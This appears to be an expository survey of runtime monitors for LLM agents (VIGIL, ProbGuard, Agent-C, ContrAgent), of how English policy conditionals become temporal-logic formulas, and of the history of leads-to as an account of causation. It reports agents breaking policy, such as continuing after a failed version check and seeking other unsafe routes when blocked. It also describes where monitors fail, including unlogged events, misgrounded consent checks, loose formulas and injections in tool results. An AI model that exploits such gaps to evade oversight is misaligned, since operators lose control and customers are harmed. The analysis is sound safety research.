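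VIGIL probably did better because Li and colleagues discarded runs with ambiguous rules and runs whose records lacked the evidence needed to judge them. A deployed monitor has to deal with both kinds of run.

Violations were also unusually common, occurring in almost half of the runs. If only 1 run in 100 broke a rule and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 runs would contain 100 violations. VIGIL would catch about 96 of them and raise about 990 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eleven would be real. The confirmed share was higher in a trial on 216 runs with published toolkits from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, where 34 of 44 alarms were confirmed. In one confirmed case, the Databricks instructions required the agent to stop if its command-line program was missing or out of date. The agent continued even though the version check returned no match.

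Checking a run took 4.4 seconds on average. A language model spent almost all of that time translating the documentation into rules, and the solver took only 0.27 seconds. The translation also has problems, which are part of the wider question of what people mean by "if B, then A".

### Predicting a violation

A monitor for bounded leads-to can report a violation only once the deadline has passed. ProbGuard is designed to warn earlier by estimating how likely a violation is. Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The risk is already rising when the robot first walks out, although it has not yet broken the rule.

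ProbGuard reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. It estimates these probabilities mostly by counting transitions. In the stove example, the stove came on next in 31 of 184 transitions from the state "stove off, robot in kitchen", so that step gets a probability of about 17%. For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard combines the chain with a countdown monitor much like the five-state one described earlier. As defined in the paper, this countdown still accepts a response K + 1 steps after a trigger, although the formula allows only K. During a run, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will stay within the rule and intervenes if that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

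Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in seven simulated driving scenarios, using driving software that contains neural networks but no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. With the threshold at 0.3, it raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds depending on the scenario. In three of the seven scenarios, the average was under a second, which leaves little time to respond. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard then also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

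ProbGuard was also tested on a simulated household agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini. Without monitoring, 40.6% of the agent's runs were unsafe and it completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard halted the agent at a strict threshold of 0.9, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but task completion fell to 10.4%. When ProbGuard instead added a warning to the agent's prompt and let it reconsider, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks.

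All of these predictions come from little data. Each chain was built from 30 runs, but Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee on the error would need at least 530 runs for the household agent and 185 for the driving software. That guarantee would also assume that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. If the robot behaves differently after an earlier warning and no recorded fact shows that warning, the probabilities will be wrong no matter how many runs are used. Each check is fast enough to be practical, taking about a tenth of a second for driving and, with stored results, under 50 milliseconds for the household agent.

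### Who decides that an event happened?

Every rule depends on a procedure that decides whether a proposition such as "the agent is paused" is true at a given moment. Researchers call this grounding the proposition. The checker does not verify the answer, so even a correct checker can return the wrong verdict if the answer is wrong.

VIGIL relies heavily on extracting file names, options and other arguments from commands and scripts. When Li and colleagues removed this step, the share of violations that VIGIL found fell from 96% to 64%. Events that never reach the log are a harder problem. VIGIL missed one violation in which the agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between those two steps, but the script appeared in the log as a single event.

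Agent-C reads many of its facts from the tools' data, which is more reliable than the conversation. But some policies require the customer's explicit consent, which appears only in the conversation. For these cases the researchers added a tool called action_confirmed, which only records the customer's approval in the trace. If the model misreads "let me think about it" as a yes and calls this tool, the trace satisfies the precedence rule "no change without approval" even though the customer has not approved.

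ProbGuard's driving rules rely on the driving software's own perception module to detect conditions such as "yellow light ahead." If the module misses the light, the trigger never becomes true, and the rule about stopping is vacuously satisfied whether or not the car stops.

ContrAgent uses only fixed tests, such as whether a tool name occurs or a piece of text matches a pattern. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* examines how much grounding errors matter on 5,435 recorded runs that SOPBench labels unsafe. ContrAgent detected 75.1% of these runs. Correcting the most influential proposition by hand, which was whether the final action had succeeded, raised this only to 75.4%. ContrAgent missed the remaining quarter because no contract covered what went wrong. Fixed tests can therefore be very accurate, but they limit what the rules can cover. In another test, on attacks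 hidden in emails and other tool results, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only changed the agent's reply.

If developers try to close such gaps by having a language model judge the proposition, the monitor won't detect the model's mistakes. Suppose the rule is "no release before verification has passed", and the model judges whether a file has passed. If it wrongly passes 5% of faulty files, about 50 out of 1,000 faulty files could be released, and the monitor would still correctly report that every release followed a pass.

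### What a perfect score measures

Agent-C's 100% conformance means that the agent's tool calls in the tested runs followed the rules as the researchers wrote them. This is expected, since Agent-C releases a call only after its solver accepts it. The score is good evidence that the software works as designed, but it is less informative about whether the researchers chose the right rules.

The refund policy in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* shows how a formula can differ from the English rule it is meant to express. The English rule requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula requires the payment method to match the original or its identifier to contain the text "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so a refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy the formula and go through unless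 another rule or the payment tool caught it.

An agent can also conform to the policy without completing its task. Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C followed the policy in every ordinary retail run but completed only 80% of the tasks.

An agent's score can change a great deal with the choice of rules. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* applies 37 rules to recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and measures how often an agent succeeds on all four attempts at a task without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7 scored 0% in all three domains. Nearly all of its successful runs broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, which has little to do with harm, it scored 59%, 26% and 19%. The researchers included only rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out any that needed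 facts from the database.

### Safe actions and finished tasks

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies. They searched for these in May 2026, before the papers on VIGIL and ContrAgent appeared. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but conclude that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

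The main concern in one study on τ-bench is the "verifier tax": a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes to the same goal. Agent-C did far better on the same benchmark, even though its measure of completed tasks also requires both success and compliance. The difference could come from the models, the rules, or what each monitor does after it blocks a call. Agent-C makes the model try again and explains the failure if retrying doesn't work, which may help the agent find a permitted route.

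Dantas and colleagues examined nine of the field's main claims and gave seven the lowest grade for certainty of evidence, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They rate the AgentSpec paper's risk of bias as moderate because it has a clear method but a curated benchmark and no independent replication. They rate the AgentVerify paper's risk as high. Papers in that group have limited tests in a single domain, claims without numbers, or results that a language model graded with nothing to check its grades against.

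These ratings also seem fair to me for the newer papers, in which each team tested its own system, usually against rival systems it had configured itself.

### Do any of these papers make causal claims?

The rules in these four systems describe order, timing and permitted values. None of the papers claims that a rule's trigger causes the required response, though causal language appears in their explanations of violations.

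Li and colleagues write that VIGIL identifies the "responsible" tool call. It uses the solver to find a smallest set of conditions that the record contradicts, then looks up which event each condition belongs to. For a precedence rule, this gives the call that lacked its precondition, which is the one to block. For a leads-to rule, it gives the trigger. If the refund agent ignored an alert, VIGIL would identify the alert as responsible, even though the alert worked correctly and the fault lies with whatever kept the agent from pausing.

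Li and colleagues also list "root causes" for some of the violations in their trial. One is that NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, and the explanation is plausible. But the researchers don't report rerunning the agent with a retry limit, which would be the obvious test.

ProbGuard's probabilities are also easy to read as causal. In one left-turn scenario, the estimated collision risk for a slow-moving car was 47% when no road user with priority was ahead and 57% when a vehicle with priority was ahead. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to unsafe yielding. They may be right, but the estimates are based on how often collisions followed each state in the recorded drives, and the two groups of drives may have differed in other ways.

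The best causal evidence in these papers concerns the monitors. Running the same tasks with and without a monitor is an intervention, so the comparison can show whether the monitor changes what the agent does. ProbGuard's household test comes closest to the shop's question, because its milder setting only adds an alert to the agent's prompt. With these alerts, the share of unsafe runs fell from 40.6% to 14.1%. This supports the general causal claim that alerts make this agent behave more safely, but it doesn't show whether a particular alert changed a particular run.

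## What do people mean when they write "if B, then A" in a requirement?

Developers usually start with a policy in ordinary English and turn it into formulas later. The refund shop's policy might read, "If an alert goes off, the agent pauses." This may also mean that the agent pauses only after an alert, and it doesn't specify whether the agent must pause immediately or just at some point. The formula □(B → ◇A) settles both questions, although whoever wrote the policy may not have considered either.

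### Sufficient, or also necessary?

If someone says "If you mow the lawn, I will give you five dollars", most people conclude that they won't get the money unless they mow. Logically, the speaker could also pay five dollars for a tidy room. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how listeners strengthen "if" to "if and only if", and how they usually also infer that the first event causes the second and happens before it. They don't do this with every conditional. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" doesn't suggest that the pizza depends on John's hunger.

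Researchers who formalise such sentences have chosen opposite defaults. Fischbach, Hauptmann and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Causality Extraction from Requirements*, read "if" as "if and only if". Read literally, their example, "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown", doesn't specify what should happen when there is no error, so a tester can't tell whether a message without an error is a fault. They note that EARS, a set of sentence templates for requirements, has the same convention. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two benchmarks for translating English into logic, flags such sentences as ambiguous and keeps the one-way reading unless the context clearly favours "if and only if".

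The two-way reading causes trouble when several rules share an effect. Suppose the shop adds "If a manager asks, the agent pauses." If both rules mean "if and only if", pausing at a manager's request when there is no alert breaks the rule about alerts. Fischbach and colleagues therefore join the causes with "or", so that the agent pauses if and only if there is an alert or a request. The shop would then have to edit this rule for every new reason to pause, whereas with the one-way reading it could add another leads-to rule.

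The rule determines which half of the meaning matters more for safety. A missing pause after an alert is dangerous, while an extra pause only causes delay. But for "If a reviewer approves a refund, the agent pays it", the danger is a payment without approval, which the literal reading allows.

### How practitioners read conditionals

In a 2021 survey, 104 people who work with requirements each read 12 conditional sentences from three sources. For each sentence, they said whether B is only sufficient for A or also necessary, and when A follows.

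The practitioners disagreed about necessity, even for systems whose behaviour they knew, so it is hard to defend either default as what people mean. They agreed more that time matters, and called the order in time irrelevant in only 13% of the 1,248 answers. A formula with no temporal operators would leave out something most readers take the sentence to mean.

Readings also tended to vary with the wording. "While" suggests that two conditions hold at the same time, whereas "if" and "when" can also introduce a trigger with a later response. A policy writer can't rely on any of these words to convey "within thirty seconds" or "only if".

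The researchers matched the possible answers to formulas:

| When A follows | If B is sufficient | Added if B is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time | □(B → A) | □(¬B → ¬A) |
| In the next state | □(B → ○A) | □(¬B → ¬○A) |
| Eventually | □(B → ◇A) | □(¬B → ¬◇A) |

The first two rows work as intended. In the second, a pause in the next state requires an alert now. The last row looks similar, but its formula for necessity is much too strong.

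### Why the last formula fails

The formula □(¬B → ¬◇A) requires that whenever there is no alert, no pause ever comes from then on. Suppose a run starts without an alert:

1. B is false at position 0, so ¬◇A must hold there. This means that A is false at position 0 and at every later position. The agent can never pause.
2. Now add the leads-to rule, □(B → ◇A), and suppose an alert comes at some position j. The rule requires a pause at j or later, which step 1 has ruled out. So there can never be an alert either.

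Any run that starts without an alert and satisfies both formulas therefore contains no alerts and no pauses. The answered trace from earlier, with an alert at position 1 and a pause at position 3, violates the necessity formula even though it shows the behavior the shop wants. Of the three example traces, only the quiet one satisfies both formulas.

Even if the alarm goes off at position 0, the agent may pause only while B has been true at every position since then, so the alarm would have to keep sounding until the pause.

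The mistake is easier to see in an equivalent form of the formula, □(◇A → B), which requires an alert now whenever a pause lies ahead. But a necessary condition for a pause should require only that an alert happened at least once before it. The problem doesn't arise in the first two rows of the table because each possible pause has only one position where the alert could be.

### The precedence rule as a repair

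The usual repair is the precedence rule ¬A W B, which forbids pausing before the first alert. Together with leads-to, it gives

□(B → ◇A) ∧ (¬A W B).

The answered and quiet traces satisfy this formula. The unanswered trace violates its first half, and a run with a pause but no alert violates its second.

However, a single alert permits every later pause, just as a single approval can permit every later payment. The practitioners who read B as necessary presumably didn't mean that.

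A nested rule can deal with recurring events. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that, whenever it is at street 5, must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. The formula puts an "until" inside an "always". If A now stands for the moment when a pause begins, the shop could use the same shape and add

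□(A → ○(¬A W B)).

After each pause begins, no other pause may begin until there is another alert. The "next" operator delays the ban by one state because A is true when the first pause begins. Weak until is the right choice because the shop doesn't want to require another alert.

This version can be too strict. If alerts about refunds 17 and 18 both arrive before the first pause, that pause uses up both alerts, and the agent is not allowed to pause again for refund 18. The formula needs identifiers to tell the alerts apart, just as leads-to does.

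### How people misread the formulas

Even when the English is clear, people often write the wrong formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) tested students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. When translating English into LTL, the students got 47% of their answers wrong in each of two rounds, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Both groups did better when translating LTL into English, with the students getting 23% and 24% wrong and the researchers 15%.

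The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always". This would turn the shop's rule into B → ◇A, which applies only to position 0. The unanswered trace has no alert at position 0, so it would satisfy the rule, and a monitor would pass an agent that ignored its alert.

Confusing "until" with "weak until" changes the meaning of the precedence rule. Half of the students in the 2021 round confused the two when translating formulas into English, as did 9 of the 11 students in 2022. With ordinary until, the rule becomes ¬A U B, which requires an alert to occur eventually. A run in which nothing goes wrong would then violate the rule because it has no alert.

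Some participants also assumed that the second half of a conditional applied to the next state. An author who believes this might write □(B → A) to mean "pause in the next state", but the formula requires a pause in the same state as the alert. Others turned "if x then y" into "both x and y hold". Applied to the shop's rule, that gives □(B ∧ ◇A), which requires an alert in every state.

Most of these errors concern when a condition applies. None of Greenman and colleagues' eleven categories is specifically for writing a conditional backwards or confusing "if" with "only if". But most of their questions had one intended meaning, so they weren't designed to reveal the disagreement about necessity found in the practitioner survey.

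### Can language models do the translation?

A developer could instead give the policy to a language model. In November 2026, Schön and colleagues published results for two of the newest models. They counted a formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended one.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Robot errands, such as visiting places and moving objects | 91.0% | 88.5% |
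| Sentences about colours, with many kinds of nested formula | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands for a rover in a mine | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The middle test is the hardest and perhaps the most relevant to rules like the repaired one above. Its sentences come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), which found that models succeeded less often as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested. The length of the English sentence predicted difficulty less consistently. All three tests use short instructions, though, and a company policy usually leaves more unstated.

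The clearest evidence on direction and necessity comes from tests of slightly older models. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, for a total of 450 formulas. Depending on the model, between 63% and 83% were correct.

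Two short requirements did much worse than the rest. One allows a manual override unless either of two special conditions holds. Only 17% of its translations were correct, and four of the six models never got it right. A typical wrong formula had the form "if the mode is selected and neither condition holds, then the override is permitted". This formula is automatically true whenever one of the special conditions holds, so it doesn't forbid the override then, as the requirement does. The other requirement lets only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else may only listen. 27% of its translations were correct, because the models often covered the speaker and left out the listeners, or the reverse.

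Both requirements limit who may do something or when, and together they account for about 40% of the wrong formulas. The shop's rule about approved refunds is the same kind of requirement. If a model translates it as "approval leads to payment", the formula will look reasonable, but the monitor will let unapproved payments through.

Newcomb and Ochoa don't count errors of direction separately, but their other categories give some idea of how common they are. They recorded 23 errors that could make a formula true even though the requirement was broken, and 7 that added an implication the requirement didn't contain. The largest group, with 32 errors, was missing logic, which would include dropping one side of an "only" rule. Another 29 were badly formulated propositions, and 18 were omitted temporal operators.

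Other studies found errors of timing and naming. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. In one example, its formula required an output immediately on entering a mode, which the original requirement did not. *GinSign* (2025) tested Lang2LTL, an earlier translator, which chose the right operators every time but matched every proposition to the right part of the system in only 39% to 74% of cases, depending on the setting. In the shop example, this kind of error could produce a correctly structured leads-to formula that refers to the wrong alarm.

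There is less evidence on policies for AI agents. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's rule language. With a small model as the agent, the translated and hand-written rules both gave 100% conformance and 42% of tasks completed. The translated rules included some unnecessary checks, but these did no visible harm. This policy is easier to translate because it states the order explicitly, for example that the agent must confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. The test would also miss a faulty rule if no task depended on it.

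A monitor can't check a condition that the translation left out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore recommends confirming before deployment that at least one formal rule covers each requirement in the policy. This would catch a requirement that the model skipped entirely, but "approval leads to payment" might still pass because it mentions approvals and payments.

Short example traces would expose that kind of mistake better. The shop could show the policy's author a run with a pause but no alert, and a run with one alert followed by two separate pauses, and ask which of them the policy allows. The first answer settles whether an alert is necessary, and the second settles whether each pause needs its own alert. The author can answer without reading LTL, and software can then check that the formula allows and forbids the same runs.

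## Why was leads-to proposed as a formal account of causation?

Example traces can show a policy's author when the agent must pause, but not whether the alert must cause the pause. That difference matters to customers, who describe what a system should cause, and to accident investigators, who describe what caused a disaster. Most verification tools, however, accept only formulas about which states occur and in what order. In 1996, two British research groups, one working on requirements and the other on accident reports, tried to connect causal descriptions to such formulas.

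Leads-to was an obvious candidate because it expresses that one event inevitably follows another, while allowing for a delay between them. Ladkin, who rejects the idea, illustrates the case for it with a sensor that triggers a switch, which closes a valve. There may be a short delay at each step, but what usually matters for analysing an accident is that the next event inevitably follows.

The idea also has a respectable ancestry. As Ladkin recounts, the philosopher David Hume gave two definitions of a cause in the eighteenth century. In the first, a cause is an object followed by another, where everything similar to the first is followed by something similar to the second. Leads-to is close to this, with "always" for the regularity and "eventually" for the following. (Hume's second definition, that without the first object the second would never have existed, has no counterpart in the formula.)

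Leads-to also had practical advantages. Engineers already used temporal logic to prove that a design meets its requirements. If the requirement is that no accident happens, describing an accident in the logic amounts to showing how the system failed to meet it. Because leads-to is transitive, an investigator could join single steps into a chain that ends in the accident.

### A causal language for requirements

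Moffett, Hall, Coombes and McDermid (1996), in *A Model for a Causal Logic for Requirements Engineering*, kept the causal words and attached timing rules to them. Their language describes conditions and events. A condition, such as "the agent is paused", holds over one or more periods of time. An event happens at an instant, and the start and end of each condition are events.

Here are their main causal relations, with examples from the refund agent.

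| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| direct cause | one condition brings about another, which starts as the first ends | a stop signal brings about a pause |
| leads_to | a chain of one or more direct causes | an alert brings about a stop signal, which brings about a pause |
| sustains | one condition keeps another going | an open review keeps the agent paused |
| terminates | one condition ends another | a reviewer's release ends the pause |
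| prevents | one condition keeps another from holding | a pause keeps payments from going out |

The word "while" adds a condition that must also hold, as in "an alert, while the agent is running, causes a pause". Ladkin suggests that terminating a condition reduces to causing its absence, and that preventing a condition reduces to sustaining its absence.

The relation leads_to, written with an underscore, requires a chain of direct causes, unlike the similarly named temporal operator. The agent that pauses every hour satisfies □(B → ◇A) even with its alarm disconnected, but leads_to does not hold between its alerts and its pauses because no such chain connects them.

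Moffett and colleagues held that causation implies regular succession, but that succession does not establish causation. In their example, an early symptom of syphilis can regularly come before a later one without causing it, because the infection causes both.

Their axioms follow the same principle. Nearly all have the form "if this causal relation holds between A and B, then their times are related in this way". So we can use a log to refute a causal claim but not to confirm one. Suppose a developer claims that the stop signal is the direct cause of the pause. If the log shows that the signal ended ten minutes before the pause began, the claim is false. If the pause began exactly as the signal ended, the claim may be true, but the hourly save could have fallen due at that moment and caused the pause instead.

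The limits of this approach became clear when Moffett and colleagues applied the language to an accident in which a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. They analysed the part involving the braking system. They assumed some causal links, added physical definitions, and stated the further causal links they wanted to prove. Ladkin objects that these goals are all positive causal claims, while the timing axioms can yield only negative ones.

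He makes an exception for claims that follow by definition. For example, if an analyst assumes that weight on the wheels directly causes an "on the ground" signal, and that the signal directly causes the brakes to become available, then it follows that weight on the wheels leads_to the brakes becoming available. But the analyst has to assume both direct causes, which are what an investigator would want to establish.

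Negative conclusions might still be useful. If landing is supposed to cause braking and the timings show that it did not on this occasion, the investigator knows to look for something that interfered. Ladkin doubts that this helps much, because after most accidents investigators already know that something interfered.

### Three Mile Island as a formula to prove

The second group went further and used temporal leads-to itself to represent the causal steps in an accident. Telford and Johnson (1996), in *Cross-viewpoint Consistency in Accident Investigations*, wanted a way to compare different accounts of the same disaster. They chose the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which had produced three major reports and a literature whose bibliography runs to more than four hundred pages.

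Leads-to was proposed partly because of the poor quality of accident reports. Burns (2000), in *Analysing Accident Reports Using Structured and Formal Methods*, a thesis from the same group at Glasgow, lists typical faults. In the report on the 1996 Channel Tunnel fire, the same train has two names, and it is unclear who approved some of the designs. A formula needs one name for each thing, so its writer has to settle such questions. Johnson and Telford (1996), in *Extending the application of formal methods to analyse human error*, also hoped that proofs would identify the causal relationships that must be broken to prevent future failures.

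At Three Mile Island, a maintenance error shut off valves in the plant. Most of the safety measures worked, but a relief valve stuck open and let too much water escape from the primary circuit, which carries heat away from the reactor core. Telford and Johnson worked from two published accounts, one by Fremlin and the other by Bignell and Fortune. Their main formula for each account is

Opconds → (Enabled(Cat) ⇝ LOCA).

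The arrow ⇝ means leads-to. LOCA stands for "loss of coolant accident", which they define as the point when water stops flowing around the core. Cat stands for the catastrophic actions. For Fremlin's account, these are a faulty pressure indicator, a faulty relief valve, and a fault in either the water purifier or the air supply to a valve. Enabled(Cat) means that these actions could happen next, not that they have happened.

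Opconds describes how the plant works, and has three parts:

- The initial conditions give the state of the plant beforehand. For example, the relief valve is closed and the water is flowing normally.
- The next-state relation lists the steps that the plant can take, whether ordinary or catastrophic. It also allows steps in which nothing changes.
- The fairness condition requires that an action which keeps becoming possible eventually happens.

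The formula means that in a plant that works like this, once the catastrophic actions become possible, the coolant is eventually lost.

The proof relies heavily on the fairness condition, which Telford and Johnson apply to catastrophic actions as well as ordinary ones. If the relief valve can always fail in the model, it will fail. This is harmless for reconstructing an accident in which the valve did fail, but an investigator can't use the proof to determine whether the failure was likely or avoidable.

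### From quotation to formula

Telford and Johnson set a leads-to formula beside each causal passage in the two accounts. In one passage, Fremlin writes that the main feedwater system malfunctioned at about 4 a.m., "apparently as a result of failure either of the demineraliser" (the water purifier) or of the air supply to a valve. With their abbreviations written out, the formula is

(demineraliser fails ∨ air supply fails) ⇝ ¬(main feedwater works).

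The formula omits the time of day and the word "apparently", and it changes the meaning of "or". Fremlin means that one of the two faults actually stopped the feedwater and that nobody is sure which. But a disjunction leads to a result exactly when each disjunct does, so the formula amounts to two general claims about causes, namely that each fault would be enough on its own.

A later passage concerns an operator. The pressure indicator had gone off the scale on the high side when the real pressure was too low. The operator then overrode the emergency cooling pumps, believing that too much water had already gone in. Telford and Johnson write

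(indicator reads high ∧ emergency cooling on) ⇝ operator overrides cooling.

This leaves out the belief that explains the operator's action. It also makes the override inevitable whenever the indicator reads high and the cooling is on, although a better-trained operator might have checked another instrument. Telford and Johnson acknowledge that they treat the operators as automatons and propose adding a logic of belief later.

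In the last step, the loss of coolant follows from the emergency cooling being off and the pressure being low. In the appendix, the same step uses the symbol for a high pressure *reading* instead of the symbol for low pressure. This is probably a mistake, since the explanation beside it still describes low pressure. But it replaces the state of the reactor with the false information that misled the operators, and a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the formula alone.

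### What a failed proof can reveal

Telford and Johnson want to prove each of these formulas from a more detailed model instead of assuming them. In that model, variables describe the parts of the plant and actions change their values. When the relief valve opens, for example, its position changes from closed to open and every other variable keeps its value.

Spelling out what stays the same can expose a gap in an account before anyone attempts a proof. Fremlin writes that the emergency cooling began to raise the coolant level, but doesn't say at that point that the level had fallen, which a reader assumes without noticing. In the model the level can't fall unless some action lowers it, so Telford and Johnson had to add a step in which water escaping through the open valve leads to low water and low pressure.

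A failed proof is meant to reveal gaps in the same way. Suppose an account left out the fact that someone had closed the backup feedwater valves for a test and not reopened them. The model would allow a run in which the main feedwater stops, the backup starts, and the steam generators never dry out. The proof would fail at the step from lost feedwater to dry generators, and the investigator would know to ask why the backup hadn't worked.

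But the fault may also lie in the translation. Fremlin mentions the closed valves, but Telford and Johnson leave them out of the catastrophic actions for Fremlin's account, although they include them for Bignell and Fortune's. If a proof failed because the valves were missing, the analysts would have to correct their own model, not Fremlin's text. The analysts may also have missed a proof that exists.

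*Cross-viewpoint Consistency in Accident Investigations* doesn't put the method to this test. Telford and Johnson assume that both formalised accounts pass, and refer to their companion work for proofs about Bignell and Fortune's account. The paper gives stronger evidence that careful translation exposes unstated assumptions than that failed proofs expose them.

A successful proof would show that the stated conditions are enough for the accident, but not that each of them was necessary, so breaking one of the causal relationships may not prevent the accident. For example, if a failed air supply and a failed demineraliser would each stop the feedwater, a demineraliser failure could still lead to the accident even if the air supply were perfectly reliable.

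### "Strong causality"

Telford and Johnson saw part of this problem. They call leads-to "weak causality" because the effect may occur even if the supposed cause never does. If A is bound to keep happening, everything leads to A, as with the agent that pauses every hour. They define a stronger relation for cases where an effect occurs only because of its cause. Under this relation, B is the cause of A if B leads to A and A cannot follow when B does not hold.

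The logical symbols are damaged in the archived copy of the paper, but the definition appears to be

(B ⇝ A) ∧ ¬(¬B ⇝ A).

The second half is much weaker than the words. It can be unpacked in two steps:

1. ¬B ⇝ A means □(¬B → ◇A), so that whenever there is no alert, a pause comes then or later.
2. The negation of this is ◇(¬B ∧ □¬A). At some moment there is no alert, and the agent never pauses from then on.

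So the formula requires only one moment without an alert after which no pause comes. The wording seems to require this of every moment without an alert, which would be expressed by the overly strong formula □(¬B → ¬◇A) from the practitioner survey.

The formula does exclude an agent that pauses every hour forever, since there is then always another pause to come. But it gives the wrong answer on both of these traces:

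| Trace | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted pause | A | – | B | A | – |
| Endless alerts | B | A | B | A | B and A alternate forever |

In the first trace, the agent pauses at position 0 without any alert. The formula is still true, because a pause follows the only alert, and from position 4 on there are no alerts or pauses. In the second trace, the formula is false because there is always another pause later. Yet every pause in that trace comes straight after an alert, as we would expect if alerts caused pauses.

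Real runs end, and if the last state has neither an alert nor a pause, the second half of the definition is automatically true. On such a run, "strong causality" is equivalent to leads-to. A precedence rule would come closer to what Telford and Johnson wanted, since it at least forbids a pause before the first alert.

The defect affects one of Telford and Johnson's own examples. They want to state as background knowledge that opening the relief valve causes water to run off but does not cause the control rods to drop into the core. In Bignell and Fortune's account, rising temperature and pressure cause both the valve to open and the rods to drop, just as syphilis causes its various symptoms. Suppose the valve opens first, the rods drop a moment later, and neither event happens again. The definition then implies that opening the valve caused the rods to drop, which Telford and Johnson wanted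 to deny.

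## Why is leads-to not the same as causation?

Telford and Johnson tried to strengthen leads-to and still got the relief valve wrong. Ladkin, who answered both groups in a series of reports the same year, doubted that any repair would work, because leads-to and causation seem to obey different laws. He gave six reasons:

- Everything leads to a logical truth. "The agent is paused or not paused" holds at every position, so it holds at or after every alert. But nothing causes a logical truth.
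- Simultaneous events lead to each other. When a pilot pushes the throttle levers, the pilot's hand moves forward at the same moment. "Eventually" includes the present, so the push leads to the hand movement and the hand movement leads to the push. Causation normally runs only one way.
- Every event leads to itself, again because "eventually" includes the present. Events don't normally cause themselves.
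- Everything leads to the clock advancing. Models of timed systems often include a variable for the current time, and it keeps increasing whatever else happens. But an alert doesn't cause time to pass.
- Leads-to is transitive, and causation may not be. Ladkin cites the philosopher David Lewis here.
- Leads-to consists entirely of logical operators, but philosophers in Hume's tradition deny that causation is a logical relation at all.

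These objections vary a lot in strength, and small changes to the formula deal with some of them.

### Requiring the effect to come later

The formula □(B → ○◇A) requires a pause strictly after each alert. Under this version, an alert that happens only once no longer leads to itself, and two events that happen together only once no longer lead to each other. But the change doesn't rule out these results for events that recur forever. In the endless-alerts trace, alerts and pauses alternate, so a later alert follows every alert and every pause. Alerts therefore still lead to themselves, and pauses still lead to alerts.

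The change also excludes causes that are simultaneous with their effects. In *Reasons and Causes*, Ladkin (1996) sees nothing puzzling in the claim that a pilot's push causes the throttle levers to move, although the push and the movement happen over exactly the same period.

Whether an effect comes strictly later can also depend on how often the log records states. In another of Ladkin's examples, an aircraft engine sucks in a pelican. The pelican's arrival and the damage fall in the same step if states are recorded a few tenths of a second apart, but the damage falls in a later step if they are recorded a few microseconds apart. Under the strict formula, the pelican would therefore qualify as a possible cause only in the finer log.

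These two objections may not need an answer. In *Reasons and Causes*, Ladkin sees little need to insist that causation runs only one way or that nothing causes itself. He adds that neither Moffett and colleagues nor Yoav Shoham, whose work they followed, gave an argument for either condition. On Lewis's account, every event trivially depends on itself, since if it hadn't happened, it wouldn't have happened.

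But part of the objection about simultaneous events still applies. Suppose one circuit switches on a lamp and, a moment later, a buzzer. Even the strict formula holds from lamp to buzzer, although neither causes the other.

### Excluding effects that were coming anyway

The definition can easily exclude logical truths by requiring A to describe something that might not happen. The clock is harder to exclude, because logic alone doesn't guarantee that time advances. The definition would have to rule out any effect that keeps happening regardless of B.

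Telford and Johnson's "strong causality" already does this. It requires a moment when B is absent and after which A never occurs. No such moment exists if A is a logical truth or the advance of a clock, so their definition avoids two of Ladkin's objections. However, an event that happens only once still counts as a strong cause of itself.

This definition also excludes some real causes. Suppose the refund agent pauses every hour to save its work, and each alert also interrupts it, making it pause within a second. The agent would still pause every hour without the alerts, so by this definition the alerts don't cause any of its pauses.

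A deadline works better. The shop could require a pause within a second of each alert, and exclude only effects that happen in every one-second interval anyway. This excludes logical truths and the clock. The hourly saves are too rare to put a pause within a second of every alert, so they don't interfere.

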